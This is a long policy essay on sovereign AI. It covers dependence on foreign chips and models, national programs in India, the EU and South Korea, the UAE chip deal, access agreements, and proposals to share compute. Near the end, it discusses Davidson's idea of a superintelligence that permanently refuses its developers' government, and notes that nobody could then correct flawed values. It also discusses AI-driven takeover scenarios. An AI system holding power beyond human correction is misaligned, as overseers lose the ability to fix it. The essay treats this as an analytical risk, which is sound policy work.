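Many governments want to reduce their dependence through sovereign AI, which means controlling some or all of the chips, data centers, data and models their countries rely on. Most of what they are building would slow a cut-off and limit the damage, but not prevent it. Citizens gain from sovereign AI only if they have some control over their government, since a ruler can use a domestic model against them as easily as a foreign one.

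### The layers of AI

Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* compares 12 countries and blocs across energy, critical minerals, chips, compute, data and models. It classifies only the United States and China as fully sovereign. South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are partially sovereign, while the EU and the UK are beginning to reduce their dependence. Singapore remains largely dependent, although its people are among the world's heaviest users of AI.

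| Layer | What a country can control | What usually stays foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power plants and the price of electricity | The chips that turn electricity into AI |
| Chips | Design, or one step in production | The other steps, spread over several countries |
| Data centers | The site, the building and the law that applies there | Chips, spare parts and often the operating software |
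| Data | Where firms store records and who may use them | The cloud services and models that process the records |
| Models | A downloaded open-weight model, or one trained at home | Chips, and often the model that developers started from |
| Applications | Software for local hospitals, schools or tax offices | The model underneath |

Control of one layer of AI doesn't make up for a lack of control over another. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) measure sovereignty as a weighted average of a country's control over data, compute, models and norms (local languages and values). With equal weights, a country that scored 0.9 on data, 0.1 on compute, 0.5 on models and 0.9 on norms would average a respectable 0.6, but if a foreign government stopped its chip supply, the other scores would soon matter much less.

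Their formula for control over models partly allows for this, because it includes data multiplied by compute. If a country has 0.8 for data and 0.2 for compute, the product is 0.16. Adding 0.1 to data raises it to 0.18, while adding 0.1 to compute raises it to 0.24. This country, with plenty of data but few chips, therefore gains four times as much from the added compute.

### A domestic data center with foreign chips and models

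In February 2026, the Emirati state-owned company G42 agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, which could perform 8 billion billion operations per second. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, a Carnegie essay (Joshi, 2026), describes an arrangement in which the money is Emirati, the chips are American, and Indian law will govern the machine and require its data to stay in India.

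Having the machine in India gives the Indian government some leverage. Once it is running, G42 can't easily move it out of the country, and Indian courts can enforce Indian rules on whoever operates it. But India now depends on the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States, which can still decide whether the machine gets newer chips.

The effect an American order could have on a domestic data center depends mostly on the model running there. Hosting Fable 5 on servers in Lisbon would not have kept it available to Portuguese customers in June 2026, because the order bound the model's developer.

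| Arrangement | What an American order could stop | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model on servers in the United States | The model | Within hours |
| Closed American model in a domestic data center | The model and new chips | Within hours, if the developer can still switch the model off |
| Open-weight model on the country's own machines | New chips and support from the manufacturer | Over months or years, as machines fail or fall behind |

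The third arrangement gives a government time to negotiate, find another supplier or wait for an election in the United States. It doesn't require a nationally developed model, so a country that wants protection from a sudden cut-off should probably buy computers before it pays for training.

Keeping data in the country doesn't necessarily stop foreign governments from obtaining it. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of protection that cloud companies offer. At the lowest level, the American company still runs the cloud, but customers can keep their own encryption keys. At the next, a local company runs the American technology. In France, for example, S3NS, which is controlled by the defense company Thales,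 runs a cloud built on Google's. At the highest level, sold mainly to armies and intelligence agencies, the system is disconnected from the American company's global cloud and sometimes from the internet.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that such orders could affect the companies' European customers.

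### What governments are buying

Meinhardt and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, reviewed the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI market to governments as a way to gain sovereignty. They conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the sellers.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells "AI factories", complete data centers that it can sometimes install within 90 days. The Stanford team found finished or planned AI factories in 25 countries. Sales to governments and national projects reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. The buyer owns the machines, but switching to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of software. American export controls can also delay delivery, as they did with Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

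OpenAI had 18 national partnerships by June 2026. Partners can adapt its models to their languages and sometimes run them in local data centers, but they can't inspect or change the underlying system. OpenAI also shelved a large data center project in Britain that the British government had counted on for its sovereign AI plans, a decision that required no order from American officials.

Smaller companies outside the United States sell alternatives, but most of them also depend on foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI uses Nvidia chips, and many developers of local-language models start from American open-weight models.

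The Stanford review relies mainly on the companies' announcements, so it can't show how well any customer would withstand a cut-off. Stanford's institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the review's four authors advises Google. Those ties could bias the review in the companies' favor, but its main finding does little to promote them.

The buyers do benefit, since many local developers who used to be last in line for AI chips can now use them, and governments can keep medical and tax records in the country. Joshi also thinks complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but she sees a middle way between self-sufficiency and dependence on one AI power. She cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that Nvidia supplied the chips for 52% of the infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide. Governments that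 use several cloud companies may still all be waiting for the same chips.

### India, the EU and South Korea

| | India | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1.14 billion | A €30 billion plan, with about €1 billion committed by July 2026 | State support for five teams |
| Compute | More than 38,000 subsidized chips | Up to seven very large data centers | Computing power and data centers for the teams |
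| Models | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages | Left to the data centers' users | Several foundation models, which other developers can build on |
| Main foreign dependence | Chips, and cloud services for government platforms | Chips | Chip designs |

India's program, the IndiaAI Mission, rents out chips for 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, and the government chose a startup, Sarvam AI, to develop a national model. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, which is investor research, reports that Sarvam's model has 105 billion parameters but that government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud. So far, the program has done more for Indian developers than for the government's independence. Singh and Sengupta add that India lacks a coordinated way to update its models and check how they behave after release, so a model that starts out under national control may not stay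 under it.

The EU has larger plans but has achieved less so far. In July 2026, it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", data centers for training advanced AI. It hopes for more than €10 billion from public budgets, including those of member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. If the whole plan succeeds, European companies will be able to train models in data centers under European law, but the US government will still have some control over the next generation of chips.

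South Korea starts from a better position than India because it makes much of the memory in AI chips, which it could withhold from American chip companies. Its government also selected five teams from companies and research institutions to build foundation models, the general models that other developers adapt. The country already produces more notable models than any other lagging country, though some may not have come from this program. Both countries have a model of their own to fall back on, but India has little it could withhold from American chip companies.

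### The case for partial control

Brookings accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, and wants these countries to work together to keep alternatives at selected layers, so that none has to accept whatever one supplier offers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four ways to gain partial control. A country can specialize in one part of the supply chain, align with an AI power, share its resources with other countries, or spread its purchases among several suppliers.

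The value of an alternative depends on what else is available. Suppose Germany develops a national model that would add €50 million a year to the earnings of the manufacturer in the earlier example. Frontier AI would add €100 million, and an open-weight model would add €70 million. All three cost the same to run.

| What the manufacturer can use instead of frontier AI | Most that a monopolist could charge for frontier AI |
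|---|---|
| Nothing | €100 million |
| The national model | €60 million |
| The open-weight model | €40 million |
| Both | €40 million |

While the open-weight model is available, the national model doesn't lower the price. If foreign developers stop releasing good open models, or the manufacturer can't use them, the national model would save the manufacturer up to €40 million a year. It therefore works as insurance, but only if the government keeps improving it. Saved copies of open-weight models provide some of the same protection for much less money, although they also fall behind newer models.

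The manufacturer benefits directly from this insurance, but taxpayers pay for it. Workers and customers benefit only if competition or the tax system passes some of the savings on to them.

National models can also be better for some purposes than the best foreign ones. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SEA-LION, a Singaporean government model said to outperform leading companies' models in Indonesian languages. People who speak those languages would get a more useful service, even if the model runs on Nvidia chips.

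### How protection can spread

Leicht worries that governments will protect national AI that can't compete. Parts of Europe and East Asia already require government offices to favor domestic models. He expects rules that push private companies to do the same, followed by barriers against American AI. Companies would then be stuck with worse tools than their foreign competitors and would need protection themselves.

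Suppose a machine costs $100 to make without AI. The best foreign AI lowers the cost to $80, but domestic AI lowers it only to $88. If the government makes its machine builders use domestic AI, it needs a 10% tariff to keep foreign machines from undercutting them at home. The tariff doesn't help the machine builders sell abroad. It also raises costs for every local factory that buys machines, so those factories may ask for tariffs too.

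Leicht argues that South Korea and Taiwan could protect young industries and later compete successfully abroad because they were growing faster than the rest of the world while protected. An aging European country that protected itself from AI would probably grow more slowly than the countries using the best systems, so opening up again would become harder each year. It would also have little to bargain with, since an AI power has no use for a worse version of its own technology.

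China is the strongest case for protecting domestic companies from foreign competitors. It blocked Google and Facebook, and its own internet companies grew large enough to become AI developers. But China also had more than a billion potential users and a fast-growing economy, and Portugal has neither.

Leicht's argument is much weaker against programs that give firms another option without restricting the ones they have. India can rent cheap chips to Sarvam and still let an Indian exporter use Claude. The danger begins when a government has spent so much on a national model that it forces firms to use it rather than admit that few of them want it. The government may then gain leverage over foreign AI companies for a while, but its exporters lose customers and their workers may lose jobs.

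### A joint frontier model

Leicht thinks the only complete protection against losing access to frontier AI is to build it. In the interview that Reed summarizes, he estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to do so. The group could include European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, whose economies together produce more than $30 trillion a year. The project would take about 0.4% of that output, or $125 billion a year. The countries could afford this, but Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay its share of such a speculative project. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, his June 2026 estimate had risen to $600 billion by December.

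The project would need around 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. India's subsidized pool is a little more than 1% of that, counting each chip equally. Washington could refuse to let Nvidia sell that many, or punish the allies by imposing tariffs or withholding military intelligence. It could also deny their engineers access to American coding agents, which now do much of the work at AI companies. Open-weight agents could replace some of these, but the best are Chinese, which would be awkward for an alliance of democracies.

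The $500 billion looks far too high at first sight, given what Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan credits rapid improvements in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

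Many governments could afford a training run of that size. Suppose a Blackwell-class chip does 10^15 useful operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. Then 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost around $110 million. India's planned supercomputer, running at 40% of its peak speed, could do them in about a year, while Leicht's 3 million chips would need about nine hours.

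But a final training run is a small part of what it costs to compete at the frontier. Researchers have to try many ideas that fail, and serving millions of users takes many chips. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10^26 operations (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

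Better algorithms would make the project cheaper only if the allies knew them. When the research group METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The allies would have to hire people who knew the algorithms or work them out themselves.

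Discovering them takes compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rough model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labor includes work done by AI. With as much labor as the leader and a tenth of its research compute, the allies would progress about 35% as fast. If losing American coding agents also halved their labor, they would progress about 24% as fast. They could do better by copying published methods, but the leader is speeding up as well. METR estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports.

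Kaplan's figures therefore don't refute Leicht's estimate, which was an educated guess, but they suggest that a model some months behind the frontier could cost far less than one at the frontier. Chinese developers already make such models with a small fraction of American companies' compute. For a government that feared both AI powers, an allied model would be better insurance than a Chinese one. It would be less useful in areas such as cyberdefense, where a few months' lag can matter.

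Some partners in a joint model might also be able to withhold it from others. Germany and Japan, for example, might pay for most of it and decide which partners could use it during a shortage. Portugal would then depend on Berlin and Tokyo instead of Washington, though it might well prefer that. Kenya, having paid nothing, would gain mainly if the allies released the weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht doubts that Washington would tolerate a release, because terrorists could download the model and American companies would have only about four months to sell each new system before a free one undercut it. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj would rather have the allies pool the assets they already own and bargain for access, which would cost much less to try.

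### What taking control of oil did for citizens

Governments have taken control of a strategic industry from foreign companies before. In the first half of the 20th century, Middle Eastern rulers gave American and European companies exclusive rights to produce oil over large areas. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in buying sovereignty from AI companies, because the seller can define what the buyer controls.

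Taking over the oil fields wasn't enough by itself. Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, but a British-led boycott kept most of it off the market. Two years later, a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. Oil producers did much better in the 1970s, when many raised their demands together and buyers had few alternatives. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages and kept many of their engineers.

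A government that seized an AI data center would be in a weaker position than one that seized an oil field. The oil was in the ground, so buyers had to come back for it. A data center needs new chips from abroad to stay competitive, and the AI company can serve its other customers from elsewhere. Yew and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They add that AI companies may also be extracting a resource, data, and recommend that governments trace where the data go and measure how much technology they actually receive.

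If Andersen and Ross are right about oil and democracy, the takeovers of the 1970s also made rulers less dependent on their people. State-owned AI could have a similar effect. In the earlier tax example, local firms paid $4 million for foreign AI, and the government recovered only half of the $3 million it had lost in taxes on wages. Suppose the supplier is instead a domestic company that makes $1 million in profit on those sales. A 25% tax on the profit reduces the shortfall to $1.25 million. If the state owns the company and keeps the whole profit, the shortfall is only $0.5 million. But 40% of the recovered revenue then comes from the state's own AI company, and the government needs fewer workers than before. The sums here are small, and competition could wipe out the profit, but if AI profits became large, the government would start to resemble an oil state.

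Greater independence from foreign suppliers can make votes count for more in countries where voters can remove their government. Portugal's parliament could keep its law on wrong diagnoses if hospitals had a domestic system to switch to when the American supplier left. But in the copper autocracy, the foreign supplier is one of the few parties that can still switch off the ruler's surveillance. A national model on his own computers would free him from that supplier without making him answer to anyone else. Two of the five countries that Brause and Mulani call partially sovereign, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, are monarchies whose citizens can't vote out their rulers.

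Even a democracy may want a national model for reasons its citizens don't all share. South Korea's interest in one grew after GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan, contradicting the South Korean government's position. Most South Koreans probably agree with their government about Dokdo, but they might not want a later government to have the national model defend its record on corruption.

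Citizens have more protection if people outside the government can use and examine their country's AI model. Nigeria's government worked with the company Awarri on N-ATLAS, an open-source model for African languages. A newspaper in Lagos can run it without government permission if it can pay for the computers.

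## Can countries bargain for lasting access to frontier AI?

Even a country with its own data centers and a national model will probably want the best foreign AI too. Its government can try to secure this through an access agreement, which promises continued use in return for something the country supplies, such as chips, electricity or money. A few countries have enough to offer to get good terms today, but nobody has found a convincing way to make those terms last once the AI power no longer needs what they supply.

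### What an agreement can cover

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht wants governments to negotiate with AI developers on behalf of the whole economy instead of leaving each firm to buy its own subscription. Developers often change their prices and models, and a single customer can't do much about it. A framework agreement would set out what the government gets and what guarantees apply to private firms. Leicht thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States pointed in the right direction, though it has since stalled.

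He wants such agreements to deal with three dangers:

| Danger | What would reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises its prices or withholds its best version | Data centers and software that work with several companies' models | Little, if suppliers compete |
| The supplier sends scarce computing power elsewhere, for example to its own training runs | Suppliers in several countries, and some computing power at home | The supplier can claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover |
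| The supplier or its government ends access | Secure domestic data centers for the most sensitive work, and a weaker allied model to fall back on | Most firms and households lose frontier AI |

A country can't stockpile AI against a shortage the way it can stockpile oil, because every answer takes computing power when someone asks for it.

### Why a promise may not last

Suppose an ally supplies a chip component worth $30 billion a year to American AI companies. In return, the United States guarantees the ally computing power that American customers would have paid $10 billion a year for. Breaking the deal would gain the Americans $10 billion a year and cost them $30 billion, so they keep it. Some years later, an American company learns to make the component. Breaking the deal would still gain the Americans $10 billion a year but no longer cost them anything.

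Both sides can foresee this when they sign. Political scientists call it a commitment problem, because the stronger side can't credibly promise to do something it will later have no reason to do.

Governments sometimes keep unprofitable promises. Leicht points out that cutting off a customer would damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. But reputation matters only to a country that still wants partners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Under anarchy, where no authority stands above states, a weaker state can still withhold something if a stronger one breaks its word, but in a hierarchy it might have nothing left that the stronger state needs.

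The deal may even speed up the replacement of the ally's component, since the component helps build the AI that American engineers use to replace it. The ally can partly protect itself by asking for things that are hard to take back, such as chips installed on its own territory, and by committing its supplies for only a year at a time.

### The Emirati deal

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than any other country in trading for access. In May 2025, its president and President Trump announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use more electricity than London does on average. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus on 10 square miles and run it with American partners. The two governments reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies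 and other approved providers, which could use it to serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 2,000 miles. The Emirates supplies the land and energy, but American companies will sell much of the computing power.

In July 2026, the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives reasons that mostly have little to do with chips, including the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the new access as a reward for military help.

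The rule still requires other Emirati companies to get a license, and it doesn't count state-owned corporations as part of the government. Two Emirati AI companies got approval immediately, but to keep it they have to become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. One of them is G42, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). If G42 complies, the supercomputer it agreed to set up in India will have an American company behind it.

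A Chatham House paper calls the Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The country got more than most could, but it may have to give up its national AI champion to keep receiving chips. The paper also describes Britain's loss of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, as a major strategic mistake.

The July rule also covers chips but not models, so if Washington repeated its June order against Anthropic, Emirati customers would lose the model like everyone else. The Commerce Department put the rule into effect the day it became public, without first asking for comments, and could presumably withdraw it just as quickly. Mattone reports that critics fear Chinese customers will rent the computing power, which might give the department a reason to withdraw the rule.

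The Emirates would keep the chips it already had, and it controls the campus's electricity. But it needs American protection, so using this leverage against American companies would be dangerous. Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026. As of October, the first 200 megawatts of the main project, 4% of the campus's planned capacity, were due to start operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The deal is too new to tell whether either side will honor it when doing so becomes burdensome.

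### A coalition of democracies

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that the United States make similar bargains with its democratic allies. Carnegie published it on June 8, four days before Washington's order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5.

The case for a coalition with the United States is that other countries can offer resources it needs. AI data centers may need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, but the American grid is adding capacity slowly, and many Americans oppose new data centers near their homes. Canada has hydroelectric power, Australia has sunlight for solar power, and Norway's government pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main investment fund. The United States would contribute chips, models and its own capital. The coalition would be an informal network, though members might get preferential treatment under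 American export rules.

How much a country can ask for hosting a data center depends on where else the company could build. In the paper's financial model, a 100-megawatt data center in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. One in the Emirates is worth about 3.5% more, largely because it would open sooner. A company that had to build in Texas instead would lose about $350 million, so the Emirates could ask for no more than that. If a power shortage delayed the Texas project by a year, the company would lose another $550 million. But the Emirates couldn't demand the full $900 million, because Finland, Canada and India would then also be better sites than Texas.

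Most allies have less bargaining power because they build data centers slowly. The paper estimates that going from approval to first operation takes 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates don't account for the Iran war. If a long war delayed Emirati projects by a year and raised their costs, a data center there would be worth about 8% less than an American one.

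Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's AI computing power could gain leverage like that of OPEC's oil exporters, if it could credibly threaten to take that power offline. They acknowledge that a foreign-owned data center still leaves its host dependent on the owner, so a host that switched one off might lose its own AI service too.

The paper gives good reasons for the United States to want partners, but no mechanism that would make the country keep its promises to them. It calls allies' worries about American reliability understandable and American technology indispensable. Washington's need for allies evidently didn't stop it from temporarily cutting them off in June.

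### How long would chokepoints last?

Allies that make parts of the chip supply chain have more leverage than countries that can offer only a building site. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI program by refusing to supply it, but expects the superpowers to develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years".

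That is a forecast, and the time probably varies a lot between inputs. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, using its own know-how and Dutch machines. ASML took around two decades to develop its most advanced lithography machines. An American company starting without ASML's help would know that the machines were possible and could study existing ones, but it would still need thousands of specialized parts. AI might speed up the engineering, but it would do less to speed up building factories and testing machines, at least until robots can do much of that work.

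The chokepoint gives the most leverage before the stronger side starts preparing to replace it. If the Americans need five years to replace the component in the earlier example, which was worth $30 billion a year, losing it costs them $150 billion if they haven't started and $60 billion if they are already three years into the work. An ally that openly threatens to stop supplies gives them a reason to start. However, if the United States and China are nearly level, even a short delay could decide which of them leads, so an ally might have great leverage for a few years and almost none afterward.

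Allies that make such threats would also have to withstand American retaliation. Brookings lists tariffs on chips, license conditions on AI processors and pressure through security ties as likely responses. American export rules also already cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their positions to apply pressure at all, and to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, calls an embargo on ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move" for countries that are losing out anyway.

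Leicht sees a better long-term asset in the work that turns AI's output into products. In the interview that Reed summarizes, he points out that if AI designs a cancer drug, someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. Germany, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work. That would give the AI powers a reason to keep supplying these countries with the best models, although the United States would also have a reason to rebuild its own industry so that it no longer needed them.

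### Davidson's two-stage plan

Davidson's 2026 post for Forethought gives the commitment problem more weight than most proposals do. He assumes American companies will probably develop superintelligence. His plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

In the first stage, countries without frontier AI keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. They should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they support American foreign policy and help the United States stay ahead of China. They can also host data centers in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies once these go public, and build factories and robots that make AI more useful.

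None of this works without an alternative to American AI, and the only one Davidson sees is China. He argues that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States denies them AI they need for their security. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider now. A threat to switch completely would also be hard to believe from countries that rely on American troops, and they would lose leverage over both powers once China had learned to copy the equipment. A milder threat is more credible. The Netherlands already limits ASML's sales to China, partly at American urging, and could relax those limits gradually.

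Davidson also suggests kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centers if the United States withdrew their access. Unlike supplying a chip component, this threat would still give allies leverage after the United States had learned to make everything itself. But the United States would have to let foreigners threaten its most important infrastructure, and allies would have to be willing to attack a much stronger country. Davidson expects that allies could realistically demand this only late in the process, when governments understand what is at stake. By then, the United States may no longer need to agree.

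The second stage is a backup to the first. Middle powers would demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States or China attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Their economies might still become small by comparison, but their people could live well and in freedom. Davidson thinks Americans might accept this because they would give up only the option of conquest, which they don't particularly want. In exchange, other countries would cooperate and leave American data centers alone.

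He has serious doubts about whether this could work. The promise binds only if the United States can't get around it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one or bombing the computers it runs on. Americans would in effect have to give an AI permanent military and political power, which many might consider insane. If the AI's values were flawed, nobody could correct them.

Verification would be just as hard. Inspectors might be able to check how developers trained a model, but they would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AIs could ever overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks the realistic path is a gradual transfer of control with no clear point of no return. Allies could therefore never be sure that the promise had become binding.

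Middle powers could take some smaller steps now. Davidson wants them to ask for the documents that specify how the US government's AI should behave, and to press for military AI that obeys international law. A future president could reverse such rules, but would have to do so deliberately, and perhaps publicly. Davidson wants allies to start early because their leverage will shrink. Even if the second stage fully succeeded, it would protect a country only against foreign interference. The United States could still stop selling it frontier models unless the AI also guaranteed equal access to them, which Davidson mentions as an extension.

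### The Vassal's Wager and its alternative

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives a more pessimistic account of relying on one superpower, a strategy it calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the strategy to succeed, the superpower has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rivals. It then has to respect the weaker country's sovereignty even though nothing forces it to.

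Suppose the chances of these four things are 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The wager then has about a 27% chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the case against alliances, because a country that refused to take sides would face the same war or the same uncontrolled AI. The choice of patron mainly affects who wins and how the winner treats the country. The scenario also assumes that AI progresses fast enough to give one country overwhelming power. If progress slowed, or if open models stayed close to the frontier, an ordinary alliance would be much less risky.

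The same researchers therefore want middle powers to use their leverage to prevent superintelligence. They propose an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of both world output and world population. The EU and India together would roughly qualify. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

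The inspections would build on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A MIRI post argues that such an agreement doesn't need every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers have some of the factories, but American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud services.

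The agreement avoids one weakness of access deals, since members would stop helping to build the AI that could later make them powerless. But it would be much more demanding, because members would have to give up foreign AI services that their companies already use and confront both AI powers at once. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the AI safety organizations behind the plan, Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what it would take, but he sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Washington could also offer the Netherlands or Japan a good access agreement in return for leaving, and each departure would weaken the others' threats. The plan is most likely to succeed if the AI powers come to fear superintelligence themselves, but then they might negotiate without the sanctions.

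### Which countries have something to trade

| Country | What it can offer | When its leverage would fade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | When someone else can make them, probably after many years | The United States can retaliate and controls some of the parts |
| Taiwan | Advanced chips | As factories elsewhere expand | It needs American help against China |
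| South Korea | Memory for AI chips | As other suppliers expand | An American company makes this memory too |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy and fast construction | When power is plentiful elsewhere | War, and competition from other hosts |
| Germany and Japan | Factories, robots and industrial skills | If AI powers automate their own industry | Slow to attract AI data centers, in Germany's case |
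| Kenya | Sites, and votes at the United Nations | It has little leverage to begin with | Many other countries offer the same |

Portugal has little to trade on its own, but it shares in whatever the EU negotiates. The EU's large market and the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips would give the bloc a strong bargaining position if its members could agree on when to use them.

A government that wins access doesn't automatically share it with the public. The Emirati deal covers ministries and approved companies, and residents can't vote out the officials who negotiated it. A parliament could insist on publishing an agreement's terms and guaranteeing service for schools and small firms. But if the supplier wouldn't grant both those guarantees and others, such as access for the army, the parliament would have to choose between them.

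The asset a country trades also affects its citizens' leverage. ASML's machines depend on tens of thousands of skilled people, so the Dutch government can't offer the machines without keeping those people willing to work. A data center needs few workers, but in many democracies nearby residents can object to it. Delays are expensive for the owner, so residents who can cause them could demand a lot for dropping their objections, such as payments for a better power grid or lower electricity bills.

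The Emirates builds quickly partly because its government can override opposition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that democracies speed up approvals for projects that pay for grid upgrades or use clean energy, so that residents still get some of what they could have bargained for. A government that abolished residents' right to object could offer foreign AI companies a better site, but its citizens would have less leverage over both the companies and the government.

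## Can computing power and AI revenue be shared with countries that have little to offer in return?

Kenya has no lithography machines or memory chips to trade for frontier AI, and many other countries could offer AI companies similar building sites. Countries in its position depend on what others choose to share. Sharing could make their people healthier, better educated and richer, but it would restore leverage only if they received something the giver couldn't easily take back. Donors have so far proposed little that would be hard to take back.

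### Four things to share, and who can take them back

A government, company or group of donors could share computing time, access to models, money, or ownership and a vote.

| What a country receives | In what form | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Credits with a foreign cloud company | The company or its government, within hours |
| Computing time | Hours in a regional data center | The host country, or over the years whoever supplies the chips |
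| Model access | A free or cheap subscription | The developer or its government, within hours |
| Model access | A downloaded open-weight model | Nobody, though it falls behind newer models |
| Money | Yearly grants | The donor, before the next payment |
| Money | A promised share of a company's profits | The company, if the courts let it |
| Ownership or a vote | Shares in an AI company | The company's home government, by freezing or taxing them |
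| Ownership or a vote | A seat on the board of a shared data center | The other members, if they can change the rules |

Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, call today's access to AI "fragile and reversible". They want the G7 to guarantee access through binding rights, jointly governed infrastructure and continuity clauses, which could oblige a supplier to keep a service running during a dispute. But these are researchers' proposals, and the G7 member whose consent matters most, the United States, ordered the cut-off of June 2026.

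### What donors have put forward

The best-known plan is a global fund for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended one to "put a floor under the AI divide". The body's members served as individuals, so their recommendation didn't commit any government. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the body also proposed a network of centers that would give researchers and entrepreneurs expertise, training data and computing power.

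The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) put the fund's initial size at $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help the least prepared countries acquire basic skills, data, computing power and a national strategy over two to four years. Contributions would be voluntary. For example, large technology companies could donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, and creditors could cancel a country's debts if it invested the same amount in AI.

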